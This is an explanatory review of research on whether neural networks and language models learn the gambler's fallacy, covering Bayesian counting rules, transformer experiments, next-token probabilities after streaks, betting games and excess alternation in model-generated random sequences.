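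| Value of a | Probability of heads after one head | After four heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Krichevsky–Trofimov) | 75% | 90% |
| 1 (rule of succession) | 67% | 83% |
| 10 | 52% | 58% |
| 100 | 50.2% | 51.0% |
| Every coin exactly fair | 50% | 50% |

After a sequence of only heads, none of these rules makes tails more likely than heads on the next flip. When the rate of heads is unknown, good training therefore teaches a system to favor heads, which is the opposite of the gambler's fallacy.

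These rules use the totals and ignore the order of the flips. After TTTTHHHH, they all give heads a 50% chance, although the sequence ends in a streak of four heads. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives an example with two coins, one that lands on side A 80% of the time and one that does so 20% of the time. If each coin is equally likely at first, a single A raises the probability of A on the next flip from 50% to 68%. The prediction depends only on the number of As minus the number of Bs so far.

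A predictor that follows the rule of succession will still sometimes favor one side of a fair coin. This error shrinks as flips accumulate, whereas the gambler's fallacy keeps adding loss at the same rate. The table compares the two kinds of predictor by their expected extra loss on a fair coin.

| Number of flips | Rule of succession | Always giving a repeat 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 bits | 2.9 bits |
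| 1,000 | 3.9 bits | 29 bits |
| 10,000 | 5.6 bits | 294 bits |

### How small networks learn to count

Researchers have checked whether networks learn these rules. Most experiments use transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. A transformer's layers contain attention heads, which combine information from earlier positions in the sequence.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained one two-layer transformer on coins with a heads rate of 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins whose rates ranged from 0 to 1. Each sequence came from a newly drawn coin, and the networks never received its rate. Each network's predictions closely matched the Bayesian predictions for its own training data at every rate tested, including 0.5 for the second network.

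The difference between the two networks also matched the theory. On coins with rates of 0.2 or 0.8, the network trained only on such coins had a total loss over 256 predictions that was 2.293 bits lower than the other network's. The corresponding Bayesian predictors differed by 2.290 bits. The networks had evidently learned both to count outcomes and how common different coins were in training.

Counting heads and tails is not enough when each outcome depends on the one before. In a Markov chain of order 1, the next item's probability depends only on the current item, and in a chain of order 3 it depends on the last three. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small transformers on sequences from order-1 chains, using a new chain for each sequence. The best prediction is close to

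(times this item has followed the current one + 1) / (times any item has followed the current one + number of possible items)

For coins, this rule gives another head a probability of 4/5 after HHHH, because each of the first three heads led to a head. After HTHTHT, it gives heads a probability of 3/4, because both earlier tails led to heads. A network that follows this rule can therefore predict a reversal, but only when the sequence already contains reversals.

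Edelman and colleagues' networks learned in stages, first giving every item the same probability, then using the overall count of each item, and then switching quickly to counting pairs. Two layers were enough to count pairs. The first brought in the preceding item at each position, and the second found the items that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. Relying on overall counts seemed to delay the switch to pairs, since networks learned faster from chains in which overall counts were useless.

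*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) later traced the imaginary counts to a special marker that many transformers receive at the start of every sequence. An attention head can give this marker a fixed weight, divided equally among the possible items. Suppose the marker counts as two coin flips, one heads and one tails. After four heads, the totals are five for heads and one for tails, so the predicted probability of heads is 5/6, as in the rule of succession.

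D'Angelo and colleagues found the same use of the marker in transformers they trained on order-2 chains with five symbols. Without a marker, the networks also counted what had followed partly matching pairs of symbols, which similarly kept them from relying too much on a few observations.

Networks other than transformers can also learn to count. In *From Markov to Laplace*, Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) trained Mamba, a network that keeps a running summary of the sequence instead of attention. A one-layer Mamba closely matched the best counting rule. A two-layer transformer matched it less closely, and a one-layer transformer failed to match it.

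Networks learn to estimate probabilities by counting only when memorising the training data is not enough. In *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025) trained transformers of different sizes on sets of 1 to 10,000 Markov chains with 30 possible items. When there were few chains, large networks memorised them and did badly on new ones. When there were many, large enough networks estimated the probabilities from the sequence they were given.

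A network that can count pairs or longer patterns might still find false patterns in independent flips. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar problem by training transformers on chains in which each symbol depends on the previous one (order 1) or the previous three (order 3). An order-3 rule can describe any order-1 chain, but it has many more probabilities to estimate. Given a new order-1 chain, the networks used pair counts. Bayesian prediction also favours the simpler rule, because a more flexible rule spreads its probability over many more possible sequences.

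In one set of training data from Feder and Urbanke's experiments, about one source in nine produced 64 equally likely, independent symbols, and the others had more structure. The networks had to infer the kind of source from each sequence. On the independent sequences, the Bayesian predictor soon gave every symbol about the same probability, and four-layer transformers learned to do the same.

### A model tested on the digits of π

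Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, tested a much larger network on sequences unlike its training data. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on 150 billion tokens of artificial sequences, each generated by a different randomly built process, and on no real text. They then fixed its weights and fed it up to a million terms of several binary sequences.

| Sequence | Loss per term after a million terms |
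|---|---|
| Rudin–Shapiro, in which each term depends on the binary digits of its position | 0.04 bits |
| Kolakoski, whose terms give the lengths of its own streaks | 0.13 bits |
| Whether each successive whole number is prime | 0.28 bits |
| Binary digits of π | 1.00 bits |

On π, the loss stayed at one bit per digit. The digits follow a fixed rule, but no known pattern in the earlier digits helps predict the next one, so for prediction they resemble fair coin flips. Even on the primes, the model beat the 0.37 bits of a predictor that accounts only for how primes thin out, so it was not treating every irregular sequence as random.

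A loss of 1.00 bits, to two decimal places, means that the model's probabilities typically differed from 50% by no more than about four percentage points. The model cannot have given a repeat a probability of only 40% after every digit, because its loss would then have been 1.03 bits. But it could have made this error only after streaks of five or more identical digits. About one digit in 16 follows such a streak, so the error would have added less than 0.002 bits to the average loss. To rule it out, we would need to see the model's probabilities after long streaks.

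### Learning to expect reversals from the data

Log loss rewards accurate predictions of the training data. If reversals are common in the data, a good predictor will learn to predict them, and it may continue to predict them for a fair coin.

Draws without replacement are the clearest example. Agarwal and colleagues trained a transformer on puzzles in which each of 20 inputs had a different output from 1 to 20. After ten input-output pairs, the correct prediction for a new input gives each used output a probability of zero and each of the others 1/10. The transformer's predictions came very close to this. Ruling out used outputs is correct in these puzzles, but it would be an extreme form of the gambler's fallacy if the outputs were drawn independently from the same 20 numbers.

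A network may not correct such an assumption when the source changes. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on sequences in which each symbol stood for a pair of items that changed independently of each other. They then scrambled the symbols so that the items in each pair no longer changed independently. In one test, after 1,024 symbols, the transformer still lost 2.309 bits per symbol more than a predictor that knew the source. A Bayesian predictor with the same mistaken assumption lost 2.299 bits more.

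Real training data come from many kinds of source, and those with unknown rates disproportionately affect predictions after a streak. Suppose five reds in a row could have come from a fair device, a full deck of cards dealt without replacement, or a device whose rate of red could be anything from 0 to 1. The table shows the best prediction if fair devices and decks are equally common.

| Share of sources with an unknown rate | Probability of another red |
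|---|---|
| None | 47.6% |
| 1% | 49.8% |
| 5% | 56.6% |
| One third | 76.1% |

A device with an unknown rate produces five reds in a row one time in six, compared with one in 32 for a fair device and about one in 40 for a deck. The streak therefore makes a device with an unknown rate much more plausible, even if such devices are rare. Data from decks would lead the system to favour reversals only if almost all the other sources were fair, or if the context showed that the outcomes came from a deck.

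Sequences that people have balanced affect a predictor in the same way as cards dealt from a deck. A predictor trained on many of Cole and colleagues' loan sessions, most of which had four good loans and two bad ones, would correctly learn to expect reversals.

People also invent sequences and present them as random. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) suggests that text on the internet contains such sequences. A language model trained on them predicts what people write, even if the text says that the flips come from a fair coin. If people write heads only 48% of the time after three heads, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' data, the best prediction is a 48% chance of heads. With Rapoport and Budescu's data, the chance would be 30%.

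Van Koevering and Kleinberg found that neither direct memorisation nor the way models split text into tokens explains why language models alternate too often between heads and tails when they write out coin flips. A model might still learn this habit from sequences people invented, without memorising any of them.

*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* also suggests that fine-tuning, the later training that makes a language model follow instructions, may discourage repetition. Some fine-tuning rewards responses that people prefer rather than accurate probabilities, so the argument that log loss removes the gambler's fallacy does not apply to it.

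### Can random flips themselves teach a bias?

The learning mechanism could also produce a bias when the data contain none. In *Latent structure in random sequences drives neural learning toward a rational bias*, Sun, O'Reilly and colleagues (2015) trained a neural network on 10,000 random coin flips. They based its design on how they believe the brain's cortex combines information over time. The network had an input layer for the current flip and an internal layer that predicted the next one, using a memory of earlier flips.

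After training, they gave the network 1,000 more flips and counted which of its internal units responded to repetitions (HH or TT) and which to alternations (HT or TH). There were only about 0.7 repetition detectors for every alternation detector, although both kinds of pattern are equally common in fair flips. Sun and colleagues turned this ratio into a "subjective" probability of alternation:

1 / (1 + 0.7) ≈ 0.59

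This is close to the alternation rates that people produce and judge most random.

Sun and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the longer average wait for HH than for HT. The network seemed to respond to both how often a pattern appeared and how long it took to arrive. When they trained it on sequences with different alternation rates, it formed equal numbers of alternation and repetition detectors at a rate of 3/7, or about 0.43. At that rate, alternations are just enough rarer than repetitions to offset their shorter waits.

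Sun and colleagues also compared the network with people. In a 1930s radio experiment, 20,099 people each tried to produce five random symbols. Griffiths and Tenenbaum modeled these responses with a parameter for how strongly people prefer alternation. After Sun and colleagues added a term for the balance between repetitions and alternations, the model fitted the responses best with that parameter at about 0.51. The detector ratio gives the same value, since −log₂ 0.7 is about 0.51. The agreement is less close for the original model, which fitted best at about 0.60 even with its worst-predicted sequence left out.

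The main weakness is that the number of detectors does not determine the probability the network gives to the next flip. A network can have more units that respond to alternations and still give heads and tails equal probabilities, because the strength of each unit's influence also matters. If the network did give a reversal a probability of 0.59 after every flip, the error would add about 0.024 bits per flip to its expected log loss, and further training on that loss should reduce the error. The experiment therefore shows how an internal bias toward alternation could arise from random data, but not that the network would give tails a higher probability after heads.

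## Do language models predict a reversal after a streak?

Researchers have tested this by asking a model a textbook question, reading the probabilities it gives to the next token, or letting it bet on the next outcome. Large models have answered the textbook question correctly since at least GPT-4. Models usually give higher next-token probabilities to recently common outcomes, which is the opposite of the gambler's fallacy, although one model gave higher probability to a reversal. In betting games, models tend to bet more after losses, but also after wins.

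### The textbook question

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models on 16 questions from psychology experiments. The models were a large, a smaller and an older one from each of the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, all released between 2022 and 2024. Each model answered every question 100 times at a temperature of 0.5.

The question on the gambler's fallacy described 150 simulated tosses of an unbiased coin. The last toss was heads, and the model had to give the probability that the next would be tails. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B answered correctly every time. They had to give the number before the explanation, so they did not reason in writing first.

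This is an easy test because the question mentions one head, not a streak, and says that the coin is unbiased. The 100 repeats are also weaker evidence than answers from 100 people, because a low temperature makes the model's most likely answer even more likely. Suppose the choice depended on one token, and a model gave the right answer a probability of 90% and a single wrong answer 10%. At a temperature of 0.5, it would write the right answer 98.8% of the time and would have about a 29% chance of being right all 100 times.

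A model can also answer a question about coins correctly but get one about small samples wrong. In another question, one post office registered 25 men a day and another registered 100, and the model had to pick the office where the men's average height for the day would more often be at least six feet. Averages vary more in small samples, so the answer is the smaller office, but Llama 3 70B got this wrong all 100 times.

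On the ten of the 16 questions that concerned beliefs about chance and evidence, the large models were right about 24 percentage points more often than the smaller ones and 41 points more often than the older ones. Telling models to think of themselves as rational investors raised the share of correct answers by about 3 points, a gain barely distinguishable from chance. This instruction could not help the four large models with the coin question, because they already answered it perfectly.

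### Forecasting independent numbers

Bini and colleagues also gave six of the models a forecasting task. A model saw a graph of 40 numbers and predicted the next two, then saw one more number and predicted again, for five rounds. Each number followed the rule

next number = ρ × current number + random shock

When ρ is 0, the numbers are independent, and the best forecast is always the long-run average. When ρ is 0.8, a high number tends to follow a high number. The researchers used 100 series for each of six values of ρ, including 0, and estimated the value of ρ implied by each model's forecasts.

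GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash forecast too much persistence, and their error was larger when the true ρ was low. They therefore tended to predict another high number after a high one in an independent series. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the true value at every ρ when they forecast one step ahead.

These larger models appeared to make the same mistake when they forecast five steps ahead, but the measure exaggerates small errors. The effect of the current number should shrink to ρ⁵ over five steps, so a forecast that moves by only 1% of the current number implies a ρ of about 0.4.

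The larger models' one-step forecasts became worse when the researchers told them the rule and that ρ lay between 0 and 1. Some of that error may be reasonable, because someone who knows that ρ cannot be negative, but not that it is exactly 0, should estimate it at slightly above 0.

### The next word after a list of flips

Anyone can download an open-weight model and read its next-token probabilities directly. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) did this in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, using 50 prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". They compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" and ignored all other continuations.

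Every model favoured heads before seeing any flips. Models that had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions usually gave heads a probability between 60% and 80%, even when the prompt stated a different rate. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, especially when the stated rate was 0% or 100%.

This preference for heads can look like the gambler's fallacy. A model that always gives heads a 70% probability will appear to predict a reversal after five tails and a continuation after five heads, so a fair test has to include both kinds of streak.

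Flips listed in the prompt influenced the models more than a stated rate of heads did. To see how models weighed old flips against new ones, Gupta and colleagues used series of 100 flips in which the rate of heads fell from 75% to 25% halfway through. They fitted a rule that keeps running counts of heads and tails and multiplies both by a number γ before adding each new flip. If γ is 1, every flip counts equally, and if it is 0.5, each flip counts half as much as the one after it.

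The fitted values ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, so every model gave extra weight to recent flips. The rule also implies a prediction about streaks. If the two running counts are level after a long series, and a streak of k identical flips follows, the probability that the streak continues is

1 − γ^k / 2

The table applies this formula to four of the fitted models. The last row shows the rule of succession after 50 heads, 50 tails and then the streak.

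| Model | γ | After 1 | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 56% | 66% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 77% | 95% | 99% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 65% | 84% | 92% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 54% | 62% | 69% |
| Rule of succession | – | 50.5% | 51.4% | 52.3% |

On these figures, the models' predictions favor streaks continuing far more than the evidence warrants. But the percentages come from a fitted rule, not from measurements after streaks. The rate of heads also changed halfway through each series, so there was good reason to rely on recent flips.

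### A record of flips or a summary of the counts

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers about a coin with the probabilities the models gave for its next flip. They tested nine open-weight models with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters. They told the models that the coin had a fixed but unknown probability of heads and that its tosses were independent.

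Some prompts then listed between 8 and 64 flips in order, while others gave only the number of heads and tails. Since only the totals matter, both formats should lead to the same prediction when the totals are the same.

For the six smaller models, the researchers measured the probability that the next letter would be H rather than T, which they call the continuation. They also asked these models to estimate either the number of heads in the next 100 tosses or the probability that the next toss would be heads. They collected only estimates from the three largest models.

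They summarised each result as a slope, the change in the model's answer divided by the change in the share of heads it had seen. After 64 flips, the rule of succession gives a 26% chance of heads if a quarter of the flips were heads and 74% if three quarters were, so its slope is 0.97. A slope of 0 means the evidence had no effect, and a negative slope means the model favoured the rarer side. The estimates in this table come from the question about the next toss.

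| Model | Continuation after 64 flips | Estimate after 64 flips | Estimate after a summary of 64 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 0.66 | 1.02 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Negative after 16 flips | 0.44 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Almost always tails | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.38 | 0.84 | 1.03 |

All six models gave almost correct estimates when the evidence was summarized, but their estimates changed too little in response to the same evidence in a list. This difference was larger when the models were asked about the next 100 tosses. For that question, Llama-3.1-8B's estimate had a slope of 0.51 after a summary and only 0.02 after a list, although the same list strongly affected how the model continued the sequence.

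Summaries had less effect on continuations. The slope for Qwen3-8B's continuation was 0.35 after a summary and 0.45 after a list. Two other models' continuations were largely uninformative about the coin. Gemma-3-27B was nearly certain of tails after 16 or more flips, and Qwen3-32B gave heads a probability of 87% to 99% after 64 flips, regardless of their outcomes.

### The model that favoured the rarer side

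When continuing records of coin flips, Gemma-3-12B showed negative recency, favoring the side that had come up less often. It gave heads a probability of 62% after a record with 25% heads, and 43% after a record with 75% heads. For 16 flips, the rule of succession gives 28% and 72%. When the researchers added new flips on a separate line, the model also shifted its prediction away from the side that was more common in those flips.

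This is a bigger mistake than the usual gambler's fallacy because the rate of heads was unknown, so a record with many heads was a reason to expect more.

The mistake depended on the format of the flips. Given a bare string of 0s and 1s, Gemma-3-12B's continuation followed the record with a slope of 1.34. It also followed recent flips when they appeared in a sentence such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on heads, then on tails", and its estimates followed the record too. The mistake therefore looks more like a response to one kind of text than a fixed belief that chance corrects itself, which should not disappear when H and T become 1 and 0.

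The records differed in their overall share of heads but not in the length of their final streak, so the experiment cannot show whether Gemma-3-12B was reacting to the latest flips or to the whole record.

### How much do new flips count?

Li and colleagues also tested how much 16 new flips changed a prediction based on 64 old ones. Under the rule of succession, the predicted probability of heads should rise by about 0.20 percentage points for each percentage point increase in the share of heads among the new flips. For example, if half of the old flips and 12 of the 16 new flips are heads, the prediction should rise from 50% to about 55%.

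The continuations depended heavily on where the new flips appeared.

| Model | New flips on a separate line | New flips on the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Rule of succession | 0.20 | 0.20 |

All three models overreacted to new flips when these were on a separate line, and two of them almost ignored the same flips when they were added to the old line. Roney and Trick found that starting a new block also changes people's predictions, but it weakened their expectation of a reversal, whereas it made these models weight recent flips more heavily.

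The three largest models also overreacted to new flips when asked about the next toss, with slopes of 0.32 to 0.38. In the example above, they would raise their estimate of the probability of heads to about 58% or 59%.

The researchers expressed the weight of old evidence as the number of new flips it was worth, so 64 old flips should have a weight of 64. Across the nine models and both questions, the weight was between 20 and 53 for a record of 64 flips and between 9 and 151 for a summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

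As a result, the same new flips could move two nearly identical estimates by different amounts. The researchers paired cases in which a model had reached nearly the same estimate from a record and from a summary, then added the same 16 flips to both. In four of the six smaller models, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far.

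### When the prompt fixes the rate

In their closest test of the gambler's fallacy, Li and colleagues told models to assume a particular probability of heads, in some cases regardless of any observations, and then showed them 16 flips that should have had no effect.

Past flips had no effect on estimates of the next 100 tosses in any of the eight open-weight models that took this test. But when asked about the next toss, four of the six smaller models shifted towards the side that had come up more. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B gave the assumed rate about as much weight as 50 flips. At that weight, 12 heads in 16 flips would raise an assumed 50% to about 56%. The corresponding figures are 52% for Qwen3.8-27B and 51% for Gemma-3-27B.

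Unlike the Berkeley students, none of these models shifted towards a reversal.

### What changes when a model writes out the counts

Li and colleagues asked three open-weight models the question about the next toss, both with and without having them write out their reasoning before answering.

| Model | Record of 64, direct answer | Summary of 64, direct answer | Record of 64, with reasoning | Summary of 64, with reasoning |
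|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 | 107 | 63 | 67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 30 | 23 | 58 | 65 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 17 | 16 | 58 to 67 | 65 |

When the models reasoned in writing, every weight came close to 64, because in at least 94% of cases each model added the old and new counts and calculated a single proportion from the total.

The remaining errors mostly came from counting. When the models were given a list of 64 flips, 64% to 79% of answers matched the true total, compared with 94% to 99% when they were given a summary. When Qwen3.8-27B miscounted in a way that affected the answer, it gave the result implied by the wrong count in 179 of 183 cases. Counting also made answers long. A typical answer about a list used about 1,900 to 11,100 tokens, depending on the model.

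The researchers put the same questions to three proprietary models from 2026. Gemini 4 Argon gave 64 flips a weight of 58 to 64, and Claude Opus 5.5 gave them 66, whether it was given a record or a summary. GPT-6 Sol gave a record a weight of 67 to 72 but a summary only 39 to 49. None of the three changed its estimate when the prompt fixed the rate. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always reasoned briefly before answering, because users cannot turn its reasoning off, while the other two mostly answered directly.

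These results are much better than the open-weight models' direct answers, and the test was harder than the textbook question. But the results cover only the three models' written answers, because the researchers could not read their next-token probabilities.

### Bets on slot machines

A model's bets should show whether it acts on an expectation. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models play a slot machine that paid three times the stake with 30% probability, so the average loss was 10% of the stake. Each game started with $100. In half the conditions every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose any amount from $5 to $100. The model could stop at any time.

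Between 0% and 3.1% of games ended in bankruptcy when bets were fixed, compared with between 5% and 72% when models chose their own bets, depending on the model. The share of its money that a model bet rose by an average of 58% after a single loss and 28% after a single win.

Someone who thinks a win is due should bet more after a loss and less after a win, while someone who believes in a hot hand should do the reverse. Neither belief alone explains why bets rose after both wins and losses.

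Some of the rise after losses is arithmetic. A player who bets $20 out of $100, loses and bets $20 again has raised the share of their money they bet from 20% to 25%. Lee and colleagues also counted any fall in the share as zero, so bets that went up and down at random would still produce an average rise. After a win, repeating a bet lowers its share, so the rise after wins means that models often increased the amount they bet.

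Even a mild belief that a win was due could have made these bets look worthwhile, because a player breaks even when the chance of winning is one in three. But the models' risk-taking also had other causes. In a separate investment game, asking models to set their own goals raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36% without changing the odds.

In a further experiment, Llama-3.1-8B went bankrupt in 5% of games when it chose one bet for the whole game, and in 85% when it could choose again every round. This suggests that the extra bankruptcies came from decisions the model made after seeing an outcome. It does not show that the model thought a win had become more likely, since a player who only wants to recover a loss might bet the same way.

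### Does talk of being "due" drive the bets?

Lee and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for language associated with belief in patterns and misjudged probabilities. They found it in the same conditions where models took more risks. But half of the slot-machine prompts included a cue about hidden patterns, which could have encouraged both the language and the risk-taking.

To show that a belief drives bets, researchers would need to change the belief and see whether the bets change. Lee and colleagues changed the internal activity of two open-weight models, but they did not target beliefs about the next outcome. They first added more of the activity pattern that best predicted aggressive betting, and this had no clear effect on bets. They then added the average difference in activity between rounds with unusually high bets and rounds with unusually low ones, and this raised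 bets. A signal can therefore predict a model's bets without controlling them, and the same could be true of talk about luck.

*Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026) found other signs that a model's bets can differ from its comments. GPT-4.1 played slot machines as a rich, middle-income or poor person, for up to 50 rounds. It played an average of 1.1 rounds as the rich person, 7.8 as the middle-income person and 37.4 as the poor person. Much of this difference comes from the instructions, which told the rich character to preserve wealth and the poor one to take calculated risks.

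In each round, the model also rated the risk and chose a word for its emotional state. When playing the poor person, it hardly changed its risk ratings during a game, whatever the machine paid out. On one machine, it described itself as cautious in 302 rounds in which it also called its strategy risk-seeking. Dubedy concludes that the emotional labels probably describe decisions already made. The reply format also listed the decision first and the explanation last. If the model filled it in that order, the explanation could not have shaped the decision in the same round.

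Raising bets after losses could make sense on one of Dubedy's machines, because each consecutive loss made a win more likely. The chance of winning started at 40% and rose by five percentage points per loss, up to 80%. A win paid twice the stake, so after three losses, when the chance of winning was 55%, a bet was profitable on average. GPT-4.1's fairness scores did not clearly distinguish this machine from one that always paid out 35% of the time. The average scores were 55 and 54 out of 100, respectively.

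### Why the right answer does not settle the probabilities

A model's stated probability of heads can be correct and still differ from the probability it assigns to heads on the next flip. When Li and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B that a source had reported a particular rate of heads, the model's stated estimate followed that rate with a slope of 0.99, but the probability of H in its continuation followed it with a slope of 0.01. With a reported rate of 75%, the model could therefore give the correct estimate while assigning the next H almost the same probability as if the reported rate had been 25%.

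Models may draw on different parts of their training data for the two tasks. Questions about the probability of the next toss often come from lessons about chance, which usually include the right answer, whereas lists of flips may include sequences that people invented.

Reasoning does not necessarily close the gap between a model's estimate and its continuation. After Qwen3-8B reasoned about a record of 64 flips, its estimate followed the record with a slope of 0.84, but its continuation no longer followed the record. Writing out flips first worked better. When the same model wrote 16 simulated flips of a coin with an assumed rate, the slope of its continuation rose from 0.10 to 0.93. The gap may be narrowing in newer models, since Qwen3.8-27B's continuation did respond to a stated rate.

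Neither Gupta and colleagues nor Li and colleagues varied the length of the latest streak while telling models that the coin was fair. Both studies could therefore have missed a tendency to expect reversals only after long streaks, even in models that always output 50%.

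## Do language models alternate too much when asked to be random?

A language model that writes a series of coin flips is also predicting them. It draws each flip from probabilities that depend on the prompt and on the flips it has already written. The probability that it writes HTT, for example, is

P(H) × P(T after H) × P(T after HT)

If a model imitated a fair coin perfectly, each of these terms would be 0.5. If it instead switches with probability 0.7 after every flip, a series of 20 flips will contain 13.3 switches on average, compared with 9.5 for a fair coin. An average alternation rate above 50% means that the model's probabilities depend on past flips when they should not. Someone who thinks tails is due also lets past flips affect their probabilities, but they are predicting a coin, while the model is producing the outcomes itself.

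### Steering the recent average back to the target

In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) asked several OpenAI models to simulate a coin with a stated probability of tails. They collected 200 series of up to 50 flips from each model at each of 13 probabilities between 5% and 95%.

The main model tested, a version of GPT-3.5, produced roughly the right share of tails on average. But the share varied less from one series to the next than it would with a real coin, and the longest streaks were too short. GPT-4's shares varied even less. When the prompt asked for exactly 50%, the models mostly repeated "Heads, Tails, Heads, Tails", which they did not do at 49% or 51%.

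Bigelow and colleagues found that a simple formula reproduced much of this behaviour:

P(heads next) = 2 × target − share of heads in the last five flips

If the target is 0.5 and four of the last five flips were heads, the next flip is heads with probability 2 × 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2. If only two were heads, the probability is 0.6. The formula always pushes the recent average back towards the target. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1.

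With a target of 0.5, the formula produces a long-run alternation rate of 5/9, or about 56%, which is similar to the rate in many series that people invent. It also never produces a streak longer than five, because the probability of another head falls to zero after five heads. A fair coin produces a streak of six or more in about 54% of series of 50 flips.

The formula is only a partial description. It cannot explain the near-perfect alternation at exactly 50%, because it gives tails a probability of only 0.6 after HTHTH. GPT-3.5 also repeated some stretches of 20 flips more often than the formula predicts. It may have memorized some of these stretches, but it wrote thousands of different ones, so it was probably not just copying from its training text.

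### More alternation than people produce

Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked six models to flip 20 coins, then divided the results into overlapping stretches of eight flips. A fair coin switches between heads and tails an average of 3.5 times in eight flips. Most models averaged about five switches even at high temperatures, an alternation rate of about 71%. People alternate about 60% of the time in many older studies, and less in some newer ones.

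The models exaggerated other human habits too. About 80% of people start an imaginary series with heads, but more than 94% of the models' series did. For most models, each flip was also easier to predict from the previous seven than it is for people. GPT-3.5 was an exception at high temperatures, and it sometimes wrote streaks of five or more.

The same avoidance of repeats appears with digits. *A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance* (Harrison, 2024) compared 10,000 series of random digits from ChatGPT-3.5 with published results for 37 people. Neighbouring digits should match 10% of the time, but they matched 7.6% of the time in people's series and only 0.1% of the time in the model's. The model still used each digit almost equally often, between 9.9% and 10.3% of the time, so equal digit frequencies are poor evidence that a series is random.

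Raising the temperature does little to correct a strong preference for switching between heads and tails. If a model gives a switch a probability of 99.9% at a temperature of 1, raising the temperature to 1.5 lowers this only to 99.0%. High temperatures also make models write nonsense. At 1.5, Van Koevering and Kleinberg found 80% of Llama 3.1's replies and 45% of GPT-4's unusable.

### What happens after a streak?

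Models that alternate too much rarely produce four heads in a row, so their own sequences provide little evidence of how they respond to long streaks. Van Koevering and Kleinberg therefore gave five models short histories of flips and measured the probability each model assigned to heads on the next flip. For independent fair flips, every figure in this table should be 50%.

| Flips so far | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 |
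|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 37% | 0.1% | 49% | 62% | 55% |
| HHHH | 57% | 0.1% | 74% | 74% | 27% |
| T | 61% | 99.6% | 45% | 51% | 57% |
| TTTT | 53% | 100% | 55% | 47% | 21% |

Only GPT-4 consistently favoured a reversal, and it was almost certain to give one even after a single flip. GPT-3.5 tended towards a reversal after one flip, but not after four heads. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 favoured another head after four heads, while Gemma 2 favoured tails after either four heads or four tails.

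A model can therefore alternate too much in its own series without predicting that a long streak will end. This may be partly because models pick up patterns from the flips they are given. When Van Koevering and Kleinberg gave a model the start of a series it had written earlier, the new endings contained pairs such as HT and HH in similar proportions to the original endings. Some models may continue a streak of four heads because they pick up the repetition in it.

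### Where does the habit come from?

Language models can alternate too much even when the prompt doesn't mention coins. Van Koevering and Kleinberg described the task in eight ways, including odd and even dice rolls, random strings of bits and steps in a random walk. All six models they tested alternated more than half the time under every description. The rate was highest when the task was to assign 20 patients at random to a treatment or control group, reaching 80% for Llama 3.1.

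They also searched for coin flips in more than two million documents from Wikipedia, a statistics question-and-answer site and two large collections of training text. They found fewer than 20 series of ten or more flips written as H and T. In larger collections, strings of these letters came mostly from computer code. In those strings, an H was followed by another H between 62% and 81% of the time, while a T was followed by either letter about equally often. A model that copied such strings would therefore alternate too little.

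Another test checked for memorisation, since a model that had memorised a series should finish it the same way when given the beginning. Five models received the first four or ten flips of a series and matched the original ending about half the time at each position, as expected by chance. Llama 3 began 97% of its series with HTHH, but it had memorised at most that opening.

The way models split text into tokens does not explain the excess alternation either. Some models can write HT as a single token, which might affect how often they switch between heads and tails. But when the researchers blocked all such tokens in Llama 3.1, its alternation rate only rose from 62% to 64%.

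These tests are evidence against direct copying, but they do not rule out the training text as a source. The search was for series written with the letters H and T, so it would have missed invented series of 0s and 1s. A model could also learn from many kinds of text that random things look mixed, even if none of that text contained a series of coin flips.

Fine-tuning may also make models alternate too much. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 before fine-tuning with four fine-tuned versions. Each model wrote series of ten random whole numbers from 0 to 10, and any number that had already appeared in a series counted as a repeat. The most common number of repeats was three for the original model, as it is for truly random series, but zero for all four fine-tuned versions. Only about one in 650 truly random series has no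 repeats.

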